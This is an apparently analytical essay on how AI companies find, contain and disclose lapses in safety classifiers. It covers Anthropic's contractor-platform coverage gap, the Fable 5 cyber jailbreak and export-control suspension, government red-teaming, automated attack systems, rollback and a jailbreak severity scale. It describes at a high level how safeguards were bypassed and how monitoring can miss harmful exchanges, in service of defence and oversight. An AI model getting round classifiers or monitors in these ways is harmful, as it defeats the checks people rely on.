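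We can't infer the classifier's recall from this episode. The classifier ran on only part of Claude's traffic, and Anthropic has published neither the percentage nor the number of prompts the red teamers sent. Finding misses would also have required comparing the red teamers' own records with the list of flags, and Anthropic doesn't mention having done so.

A company could make that comparison routine with little extra work, since its red teamers already produce prompts known to be harmful. The later search flagged 378 red-teaming transcripts from the contractor platforms, an average of more than one for each day of the gap, and the classifier can't have flagged any of them live. If someone had checked after the first few exercises whether the classifier had flagged them, Anthropic would probably have found the gap in the first weeks.

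### Listing every route and exemption

Staff can only send test prompts through routes they know about, so the company also needs a complete list of them. Anthropic's 2025 report on its new protections included a table matching each requirement of its safety standard to the measures that met it. In the row for third-party environments, Anthropic promised classifiers that were "consistent across environments". The table had no row for the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback, so a list of routes based on those requirements would have omitted them.

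It is safer to start from the traffic itself. The servers that run the model handle every request, whatever its route. If they record how many exchanges they process ($S$), and the classifier records how many it scores ($C$), the company can subtract these and the number of exchanges with a known exemption ($E$):

$$U = S - C - E$$

The remainder, $U$, is the number of exchanges that went unchecked without approval, and it should be zero. Because $U$ is an exact count, even a small gap shows up, and nobody has to estimate how common harmful requests are.

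On the contractor platforms, however, $U$ might well have been zero. A setting for internal use caused the lapse, and if the company had counted that setting as an approved exemption, all of the roughly 400,000 daily exchanges would have been part of $E$. So the company also has to examine the exemptions, with a record of who uses each one, how many people use it, what it is for and when it ends. An internal exemption with 50,000 users from outside firms ought to stand out in such a record. An end date helps with cases like the agent that ran on old instructions nobody had revisited, since somebody would have to review the exemption before renewing it.

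Language models could help find forgotten settings. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check a draft of another part of the August risk report. The review took 24 minutes. A model with the same access could search the code for every setting that turns a classifier off and list the traffic each one affects. Staff would still have to check the list, because the model might miss a setting or get its effect wrong.

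Anthropic has made a related promise in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it updates over time. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for problems. These records should include the contractor platforms, since human feedback goes into training. In August 2026, Anthropic also extended offline monitoring to most other internal work by agents that run on its frontier models. The monitoring had previously left out some employees and some work on sensitive clusters. Without a list of the work that is still excluded, nobody can judge how much the remaining gap matters.

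In a roadmap update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic described a prototype that checks whether a reply came from a particular set of model weights. To build it, the company added digital signatures to all of its internal token traffic, and has already found one extremely rare, harmless fault through them. A check on a small sample would probably have missed it. The signatures don't show whether a classifier has read a reply, but a company could have its classifiers sign the exchanges they score and withhold any reply without that signature, unless the user has an exemption.

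### Offline monitoring as a second opinion

A classifier will miss some harmful exchanges even if it checks every one. To find them, the company needs a second check that makes different mistakes. Offline monitoring can provide this check, and one purpose Anthropic gave for it in 2025 was to estimate how often the live classifiers missed harmful exchanges and how often they flagged harmless ones.

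Suppose an offline monitor finds 40 exchanges in a month that staff confirm as harmful, and the live classifier had flagged 36 of them. The classifier's estimated recall is 90%. If it flagged only 28 of 40 the next month, recall seems to have fallen to 70%. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but attackers may have changed their methods while the classifier stayed the same.

The estimate comes out too high if both checks tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half of 100 harmful exchanges are open and half are disguised. The live classifier catches 48 of the open ones and 5 of the disguised ones, so its true recall is 53%. The offline monitor catches 49 open ones and 10 disguised ones. If the two make their mistakes independently within each group, the live classifier will have flagged about 48 of the 59 exchanges the monitor caught, and the company will estimate its recall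 at 81%. Using a larger model for the monitor doesn't solve this unless that model is also better at spotting disguises.

Offline monitoring is good at finding coverage gaps. When it finds a harmful exchange that the live classifier did not flag, staff can look up the classifier's score. A low score means the classifier made a mistake. If there is no score, the exchange never reached the classifier, and one such case is enough to start an investigation.

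This only works if no single setting can turn off both checks. On the contractor platforms, a monitor could have found the gap by starting from the stored transcripts, but not from the logged flags, because there were none.

Anthropic complained that offline monitoring gave staff too little to act on. That is a fair objection if the monitoring is meant only to catch attackers, who are rare. It is weaker if the monitoring is also meant to check the classifier, because a month in which the two agree is then a useful result. The contractor gap was still open when Anthropic put less emphasis on this monitoring. The company hasn't said whether the monitoring ever covered the platforms involved, so we can't know whether more of it would have helped.

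Investigators can also search for suspicious patterns across many conversations. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic found about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic could not be sure whether the people involved intended harm. Some users in its published case studies had hidden the purpose of their work to get around the safeguards.

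Each of those 35 efforts could also serve as a test of the live classifier. Suppose one included 40 exchanges that the classifier should have flagged. Even with a recall of only 10%, the classifier would have about a 1.5% chance of missing all 40, if the misses were independent. An effort with no flags would therefore give staff good reason to suspect either a route without a classifier or a disguise that works every time. Scripps News does not say how many of the 35 efforts the classifiers had flagged.

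Investigations of this kind take a lot of staff time. In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement. It will start with only cyberattacks and only some of the company's products. It won't replace the simpler checks until it covers biology and every route.

### How long the evidence lasts

Offline monitoring and retrospective reviews need stored conversations. Anthropic argues for keeping customers' conversations with its most capable models, presumably including Fable 5, for 30 days.

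If a company keeps conversations for only 30 days, it has to find a gap within 30 days to search every conversation from that period. If test prompts reveal the gap on the second day, staff have four weeks to save the conversations before the first ones are deleted. If staff find it after 45 days, the conversations from the first 15 days are already gone. This is another reason to send test prompts daily, because a quarterly check may find the gap only after the company has deleted most of the evidence of what people did with it.

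A short retention limit also makes it harder to recognise a slow project. Suppose someone spreads 36 questions evenly over eight weeks, and each looks harmless by itself. At the end, a company with a 30-day limit would still have about 19 of them. That might be enough to see the pattern, but not if the questions that revealed the purpose had been deleted.

Companies could keep the date, route, classifier version and score of each exchange for much longer, without keeping the conversation itself. Years later, these records would still show when a route stopped sending exchanges to the classifier and how many went unchecked. Some customers may object even to these records, but keeping them is far less intrusive than storing everything customers write.

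In early 2026, Anthropic examined how changes to its data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Staff finished an internal report on 29 March, and the company promised to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not publish one, explaining that it had started a major project to improve data retention for certain future models and that a public deadline would add nothing to its internal ones. The argument for 30-day retention in the August risk report suggests that the work continued, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is on schedule without a public date or target.

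### Government testers

Companies also ask outsiders to attack their classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its voluntary work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Both tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

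Anthropic gave the testers far more access than an ordinary attacker would have. They could use versions of the model with all, some or none of its safeguards. They also had descriptions of the system's design, lists of known weaknesses, the rules for what the classifiers should block and, at critical times, daily contact with Anthropic's staff. They found weaknesses in the early classifiers, which Anthropic fixed. After one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards because fixing that jailbreak alone would have left similar attacks possible.

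The testers could also see the classifier's scores, so when they got a dangerous answer, they could tell whether the classifier had scored the exchange as harmless or had never received it. Most outsiders who get a dangerous answer can't tell which happened.

Even so, the testers did not find the contractor gap. When Anthropic published its account in September 2025, the feedback platforms had been without a working classifier for nearly four months. The testers were hardly at fault, since the company had given them particular systems to attack, apparently not including a contractor platform. A government institute could find such gaps if the company gave it the list of routes and let it send a few test prompts through each one. That would take much less skill than finding a new jailbreak.

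A clean result is stronger evidence when the tester is better at finding weaknesses. From the August risk report, thezvi concludes that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, and he doubts that even the institute is close to the best possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a classifier has a serious weakness. If a tester who would find it 80% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to 17%. If the tester would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

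### Bounties and automated attacks

When Anthropic launched its bug bounty for Opus 4, it expected the program to give a regular signal of how well the classifiers were working. But a bounty is a slow way to notice a sudden decline, because the results depend on when participants choose to work and how hard they try, and a good attack can take them weeks or months. A company that retrains its classifier every few weeks may replace a version before learning much about it from the bounty.

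Automated attacks are much faster than human ones. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of the production classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours.

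This is a strong result, but weaker evidence than 24 independent wins would be. The same system attacked the same eight questions each time, and the three generations of classifier were probably similar, so a method that worked in one comparison had a good chance of working in others. The results also come only from Anthropic, which set the goal of beating its bounty program and judged for itself that it had succeeded. The company plans to publish more details, which should include what access the system had. The comparison would be less fair if the system could see classifier scores that the bounty participants could not. Anthropic also did not report a comparison with the UK institute, which would be a harder test if thezvi is right about the institute's skill.

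The result also means we can conclude less from a bounty in which no one finds a universal jailbreak. In nearly every comparison, a better attack existed than anyone had submitted, so participants may fail partly because they run out of time or ideas. The government testers have also built automated systems that improve attacks step by step, so Anthropic is not alone in having this ability, and well-funded attackers could presumably develop it too.

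The attack system's speed matters most for finding lapses. Anthropic can retrain and evaluate a classifier within a few hours. With two more days, it could attack every new version before release, and again whenever it updates the main model. The fairest method is to run the same attack system against the old and new versions and compare the results. If the system needed 30 hours to beat the old classifier and needs three to beat the new one, the update has weakened the protection, even if both versions score 95% on the usual test prompts. Comparing the new result with one from six months earlier would be misleading, because the attack system will have improved since then.

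## Containing and repairing a lapse

When staff find a lapse, they usually have to limit the damage before a fix is ready. Even a quickly retrained classifier can take days to deploy, and the first attempt may not work. In the meantime, the company can choose among several measures that differ greatly in how much they disrupt harmless users.

| Option | Works best when | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
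| Roll back the change | A recent update or setting caused the lapse | Problems fixed by the update return |
| Refuse the affected topics | A filter can still recognise those topics | Harmless users get no answer |
| Use a fallback model | The weaker model can't do the dangerous task | Harmless users get worse answers |
| Withdraw access for some users | The company knows whom to exclude or whom to trust | Attackers may open new accounts, and honest users may lose access |
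| Suspend the model | The possible harm is severe and nothing narrower would prevent it | Everyone loses the model |
| Leave it running and train a new classifier | The lapse gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere | The weakness stays open until the repair |

Suppose a model handles 10 million requests a day and 1% of them concern cybersecurity. Refusing that topic for a week affects 700,000 requests, while suspending the model affects 70 million. But to refuse only cybersecurity requests, the company needs a way to recognise them. If the classifier has crashed, this requires a simple backup filter prepared in advance. If an attacker has disguised a request as ordinary programming, a topic filter may miss it too.

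Users lose less when a safeguard hands their request to a weaker model than when it refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. In a separate test of work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. When its safeguards diverted a task to Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, about three-quarters as high. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so this is a rough estimate of what users lose.

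Withdrawing access for some users works well against a stolen key, because the company can cancel it. It does little against a jailbreak that anyone can copy. The company could restrict the model to vetted customers, but only if it already knows who they are.

Leaving the model running is reasonable if few people know about the weakness and it gives them little harmful help. The company can also search stored conversations for signs that someone is exploiting the weakness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives research into jailbreaks as a reason for requiring 30-day data retention with that model. The risk can rise quickly if someone publishes the method before the repair is ready.

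### When rollback works

Rollback is often the fastest repair because staff don't need to understand the fault first. If a classifier caught 95% of test prompts on Monday and only 70% after an update on Tuesday, staff can restore Monday's version and look for the cause afterwards. They can also roll back a setting that someone changed by mistake.

A rollback has to restore the part that changed. In Duan's experiments, probes got worse because the main model had changed. The probes themselves were the same as before, so restoring an older copy would not help. Staff would have to bring back the old model or train a new probe.

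Rollback also removes any repairs made since the older version. Suppose version 7 of a classifier fixed a jailbreak that worked on version 6, and version 8 introduced a bug. Staff can safely return to version 7, but returning to version 6 would let the jailbreak work again. False positives can also come back. If Anthropic undid its August retuning of Fable 5's biology classifier, people with ordinary health questions would lose access again.

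If a weakness was there from the start, going back to an earlier version of the classifier won't remove it. Most jailbreaks are probably like this, even those found months later, because they exploit something the classifier never learned to recognise. The company could still go back to an older, less capable main model, but for users this is the same as suspending the new one. Anthropic's contractor platforms had no working configuration to go back to.

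### Testing a repair

After an update, staff have to retry the attack on every route to the model, because the update may reach the chat website but miss a cloud provider's version, and anyone who knows the attack can try another route. The response to a flag can also differ between routes. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, falls back to Opus 4.8 "on most interfaces" when a request is flagged, so a test on one interface doesn't prove that the others respond the same way.

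The test also has to cover the whole system. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards use a probe followed by a separate classifier, so retraining the classifier won't stop an attack that gets past the probe.

A repaired classifier may stop the exact prompts in a report but miss slight variations. Anthropic's automated test, rewind-attacker, could help find these. An attacking model, trained without refusals, gets up to 400 calls to the protected model. It learns when the safeguards have blocked it and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Staff could run this test before and after a repair to see whether the repair covered more than the reported attack.

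Retraining can cause new false positives, especially if the attack resembles ordinary work. Suppose a repair stops 20 attacks a day but raises the false positive rate on five million daily coding requests from 0.5% to 0.7%. It then blocks 10,000 more harmless requests a day, or 500 for each attack it stops. That may be a good trade if the attacks are dangerous, but it is a bad one if the attackers could get the same answers from another model.

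A company can use a shadow deployment to measure how often new safeguards block legitimate requests. A suspended model has no live traffic, though, so staff have to use stored conversations or conversations with other models. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, then had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. The new safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had.

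### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before launch, and had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless cybersecurity requests.

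Testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had joined Anthropic's own teams in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. But according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK institute found a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Dawn, citing a person close to Anthropic, reported that the government had tested the model before release and approved its deployment.

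Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the cyber safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several calls with senior officials. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he argued the bypass was narrow.

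On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order under US export control law that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which included "deemed exports", meaning giving foreigners access to controlled technology inside the United States. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. CNAS writes that the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

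The order left Americans free to use Fable 5. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic might have been able to keep Fable 5 running for some users if it had already had a system for verifying identity.

### Whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawal

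The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat and had 90 minutes to pull the model. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail and officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The government says Anthropic would not deal with the problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says the company dismissed officials' initial concerns. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything and had not received any details. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic neither fixed the jailbreak immediately nor disabled the model. Both accounts could be partly right, since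 officials who wanted the model offline could easily have taken Amodei's argument about narrowness as a refusal.

The administration and Anthropic also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

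Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, and that a rule of recalling models because of them would essentially stop all the leading companies from releasing new models. This is a good argument against automatic withdrawal, but it is weaker in this case. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than a similar bypass on a weaker model.

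A narrow jailbreak can also lead to a broader one, as the UK institute's quick progress before launch suggests. When officials first heard about Amazon's method, they could not know what else it might make the model do. They had some reason to want the model offline while experts tried the method on harder tasks, but that testing should take days rather than weeks.

The order's scope suggests that officials were worried about more than the way past Fable 5's classifiers. It also covered Mythos 5, which that method barely affected because the model already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it referred to "diversion risks", meaning that the technology might reach the wrong users. However, Fortune reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with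 the company. If officials were mainly worried about foreign access to the underlying model, a better classifier could solve only part of their problem.

The exploit code also weakens Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor. Its statement on 12 June mentioned only a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged the exploit code too. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the classifiers failed even if other models would have written the same code.

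On the public evidence, the jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the model from everyone for more than two weeks. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. An independent test of its claim about weaker models would have been especially useful. CNAS proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency run such tests routinely, reproducing a reported jailbreak and its variants, trying them on models from across the industry, and assessing the danger before the government chooses a response.

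There was no comparable process in June. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). On 18 June, less than a week after the order, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter on Rep. Liccardo's website, had questioned this use of export law.

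### The new classifier and the return

Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, reports that Anthropic sent certain risky prompts to a less advanced model as a stopgap before it had the new classifier. Jacobs gives no date, but the rerouting can only have protected the public version before the evening of 12 June, when customers lost access to Fable 5.

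During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier flags a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. This is more open than an earlier hidden safeguard, which Understanding AI reported had made some of Fable 5's answers worse until complaints led Anthropic to drop it in launch week.

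A block rate of 99% may not stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Protection against a persistent attacker therefore depends mainly on whether Anthropic is also right that the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help. The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in the report, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles variants.

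CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its announcement. Since CAISI apparently praised the old safeguards too, outsiders can't tell from its verdict how much safer the repair made the model.

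Anthropic's own tests suggest the repair may achieve very little. The repaired system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user who triggers the new classifier may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8. This makes sense if the goal is to withhold only what Fable 5 alone can do, but in that case the original bypass was not much of an emergency.

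Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. By September, Anthropic had reduced the problem in Fable 5.1, whose safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

Anthropic also changed the rules so that Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mainly helps defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be looking. So less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic allowed much of the kind of work that had caused alarm in June. That fits its claim that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

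On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that the decision followed an evaluation by the export control bureau. According to DW, he also said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share the repairs it makes after significant jailbreaks.

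Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Anthropic normally completes a round of training and testing within hours, so even if it needed several rounds, most of the 18 days probably went on review and negotiation.

More repairs will follow, because nobody expects to stop every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof implies that a working attack always exists, but it doesn't cover how long it takes to find one. A repair can still be worthwhile if it makes the search much longer.

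### Grading jailbreaks by severity

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
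| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They can raise it, for instance, if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

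Anthropic has described a specific response only for the most severe class, CJS-4. It promises to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it has confirmed that severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. CNAS lists possible responses, from patching to ending public access, but does not tie them to CJS levels. Below is one plausible way to match responses to levels, in which only the immediate measures at CJS-4 come from Anthropic.

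| Level | Plausible response |
| --- | --- |
| CJS-0, informational | Record the finding and leave the model running |
| CJS-1, low | Fix it in the next regular classifier update |
| CJS-2, medium | Start training a new classifier at once and leave the model running |
| CJS-3, high | Refuse or reroute the affected topics, or limit them to verified users, until the repair is ready |
| CJS-4, critical | Take temporary measures immediately, and suspend the model if these don't work |

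Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Jailbreaking a model to find the flaw would have given a large capability gain when no other tool could find it, but would give none today because every scanner detects it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

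By the same reasoning, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right. The government would presumably dispute the capability score, but both sides would at least have a specific claim to test.

When a jailbreak's severity is measured by the capability it adds over other available models, the baseline rises as companies release stronger models, and a jailbreak that would have counted as serious a year earlier may score zero. If ten companies' models share the same dangerous weakness, each company can cite the other nine and rate its own jailbreak as informational. Each may be right that repairing its model alone would change little, but the shared danger would remain.

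Adding the scores can also produce odd rankings. Suppose all four criteria run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public jailbreak that offers a slight capability gain but is easy to use on many tasks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret method that finds one kind of devastating flaw after a lot of work might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Reviewers can raise the secret method's rating, and Anthropic names a severe individual finding as a reason to do so, but they can't lower the public jailbreak's rating, even if they think its slight capability gain makes it unimportant.

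Resilient Cyber compares the scale with CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. Many organisations used CVSS alone to decide what to fix first, although it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. The new scale could cause the same problem, because a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. CNAS's own proposed criteria come closer to capturing this difference, since one of them is whether a jailbreak works only for single questions or also for long tasks by agents.

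Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, because AI companies would otherwise grade their own products' failures. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The blog's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The concern about self-grading is still fair, particularly for capability gain, where a company's choice of comparison models can reduce the whole rating to zero.

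The draft covers only jailbreaks in cybersecurity, so it would not apply to biological weapons or to a route where the classifier is switched off. Such a route would score high on breadth and ease of use, since ordinary jailbreaks would work on almost any topic. It might score low on discoverability until someone noticed that the model was answering requests the classifier would normally block.

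## What labs tell the public, and when

A severity scale can help a company decide how quickly to repair a jailbreak, but not when to tell anyone. The law requires companies to report some incidents, and they decide what else to publish. A company that discovers a route its classifiers don't cover may have good reasons to wait before announcing it, but it may also just want to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

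### Where a lapse can come to light

When Anthropic releases a new family of models, it publishes a system card, a document with the results of its capability and safety tests. The card describes the safeguards at launch, so it can't include a lapse that begins later or one that nobody has noticed.

Risk reports are more promising because they come out regularly and Anthropic has to revisit its earlier claims in them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, commits it to a report every three to six months. Anthropic also promises to keep to the descriptions of safeguards in its reports or to disclose noteworthy deviations, even temporary ones, generally in a later report.

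That later report may come about seven months after Anthropic finds a gap. Each report covers events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic finds a gap the day after that date and leaves it out of the report it is about to publish, the public would have to wait for the next report, which may come six months after that one. Anthropic also decides for itself which deviations are noteworthy.

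A company can publish an incident post at any time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI published the post after it had paused access to the model, added monitoring and restored limited access.

Some companies also publish regular statistics on transparency pages. According to its page, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material not already in databases of known images. If that number fell to 1,000 in the next half-year, a reader couldn't tell whether users had uploaded less of this material or the classifier had got worse.

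Anthropic's threat reports have the same limitation, since they describe only the misuse that the company found. They can still help other companies. According to WDBO, Anthropic hopes that other developers will learn to recognise similar patterns on their own platforms.

### Four months between closure and publication

Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap in a risk report. The table compares what was happening with what the company had told the public.

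| Date | What happened | What Anthropic had told the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | The classifiers launched without covering the contractor platforms | It had added classifiers against biological weapons |
| February 2026 | The gap was still open | The risk from known weapons was very low |
| April 2026 | The gap ended, and an outsider reported the stolen key | No change to the February rating |
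| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 launched | Fable 5 had strong new safeguards |
| 15 July 2026 | The period covered by the second risk report ended | No change to the February rating |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic published the second risk report | The gap had lasted eleven months, and the February risk was low |

The gap became public between 106 and 135 days after it ended, depending on which day in April that was. Press accounts don't say when Anthropic discovered it. If staff changed the setting for some other reason and only later realised that the old setting had caused the gap, the company knew about it for less time than this before it became public.

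Anthropic had an earlier opportunity to correct the February report. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another section of it, on the automation of AI research. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version with changes METR had already seen. So if Anthropic knew about the gap by then, it was preparing to revise the same report that contained the wrong rating for biological weapons.

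The August account was unusually frank. Anthropic gave the cause and scale of the gap, and volunteered how weak its vendors' screening had been. The Next Web observes that companies rarely publish a safety report that corrects their previous one. At first thezvi was sceptical of these risk reports, but is now grateful for them. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but had not expected Anthropic to admit them all.

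A less generous reading is that Anthropic put a serious lapse where few people would see it. The account is in section 4.5.8.2.2 of a 186-page document. On the day of publication, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) led with the existence of a new internal model. The Next Web writes that most other coverage led with the higher rating for misaligned AI. Even thezvi, who worked through the whole report, gave the lapse only two short paragraphs in a very long post. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* objects that an eleven-month gap in which logging also failed is not a minor incident, whatever the outcome.

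The disclosure's place in the report is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to hide anything, because the report is organised by type of risk and the gap belongs under biological weapons. But Anthropic could have published a short separate post, as it did two weeks later about incidents in its security testing. The disclosure was also not entirely voluntary, since Anthropic's own policy already committed it to reporting noteworthy deviations. Anthropic deserves credit for what it disclosed, but much less for how long it took and how inconspicuous the disclosure was.

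### Redactions and outside review

Under its policy, Anthropic may remove passages from the public version of a risk report to comply with the law, protect commercial secrets, prevent harm or preserve someone's privacy. It promises to mark each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted some simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. It also listed ten security controls that protect its models' weights but redacted its caveats about six of them, without identifying the six. The redactions are reasonable, since anyone who knew these weaknesses might exploit them, but they leave readers unable to judge how good the protections are.

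Anthropic also removed an entire incident from the public version of the section on misaligned AI, which is harder to justify. Claude Mythos 5 saw the incident when it reviewed a draft of the section. The Next Web reports that Mythos 5 rated it among the most informative about the models' alignment and suggested publishing it in an abstract form. As Mythos 5 pointed out, a model's review of its own maker is hardly independent, but almost nobody outside Anthropic has been able to compare the two versions. thezvi's favourable view of the report depends on the redacted incidents not being much worse than the published ones.

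Outside reviewers can help with this problem because they can read what the public can't. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text redacted from its 2025 pilot risk report and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report, it had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it later received a private supplement with some of the evidence.

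On its transparency page, Anthropic describes risk reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", but its policy requires a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Dangerous abilities in biology are not enough on their own to require a review. The rule did not apply in August because Anthropic had concluded that none of its models had crossed the research threshold.

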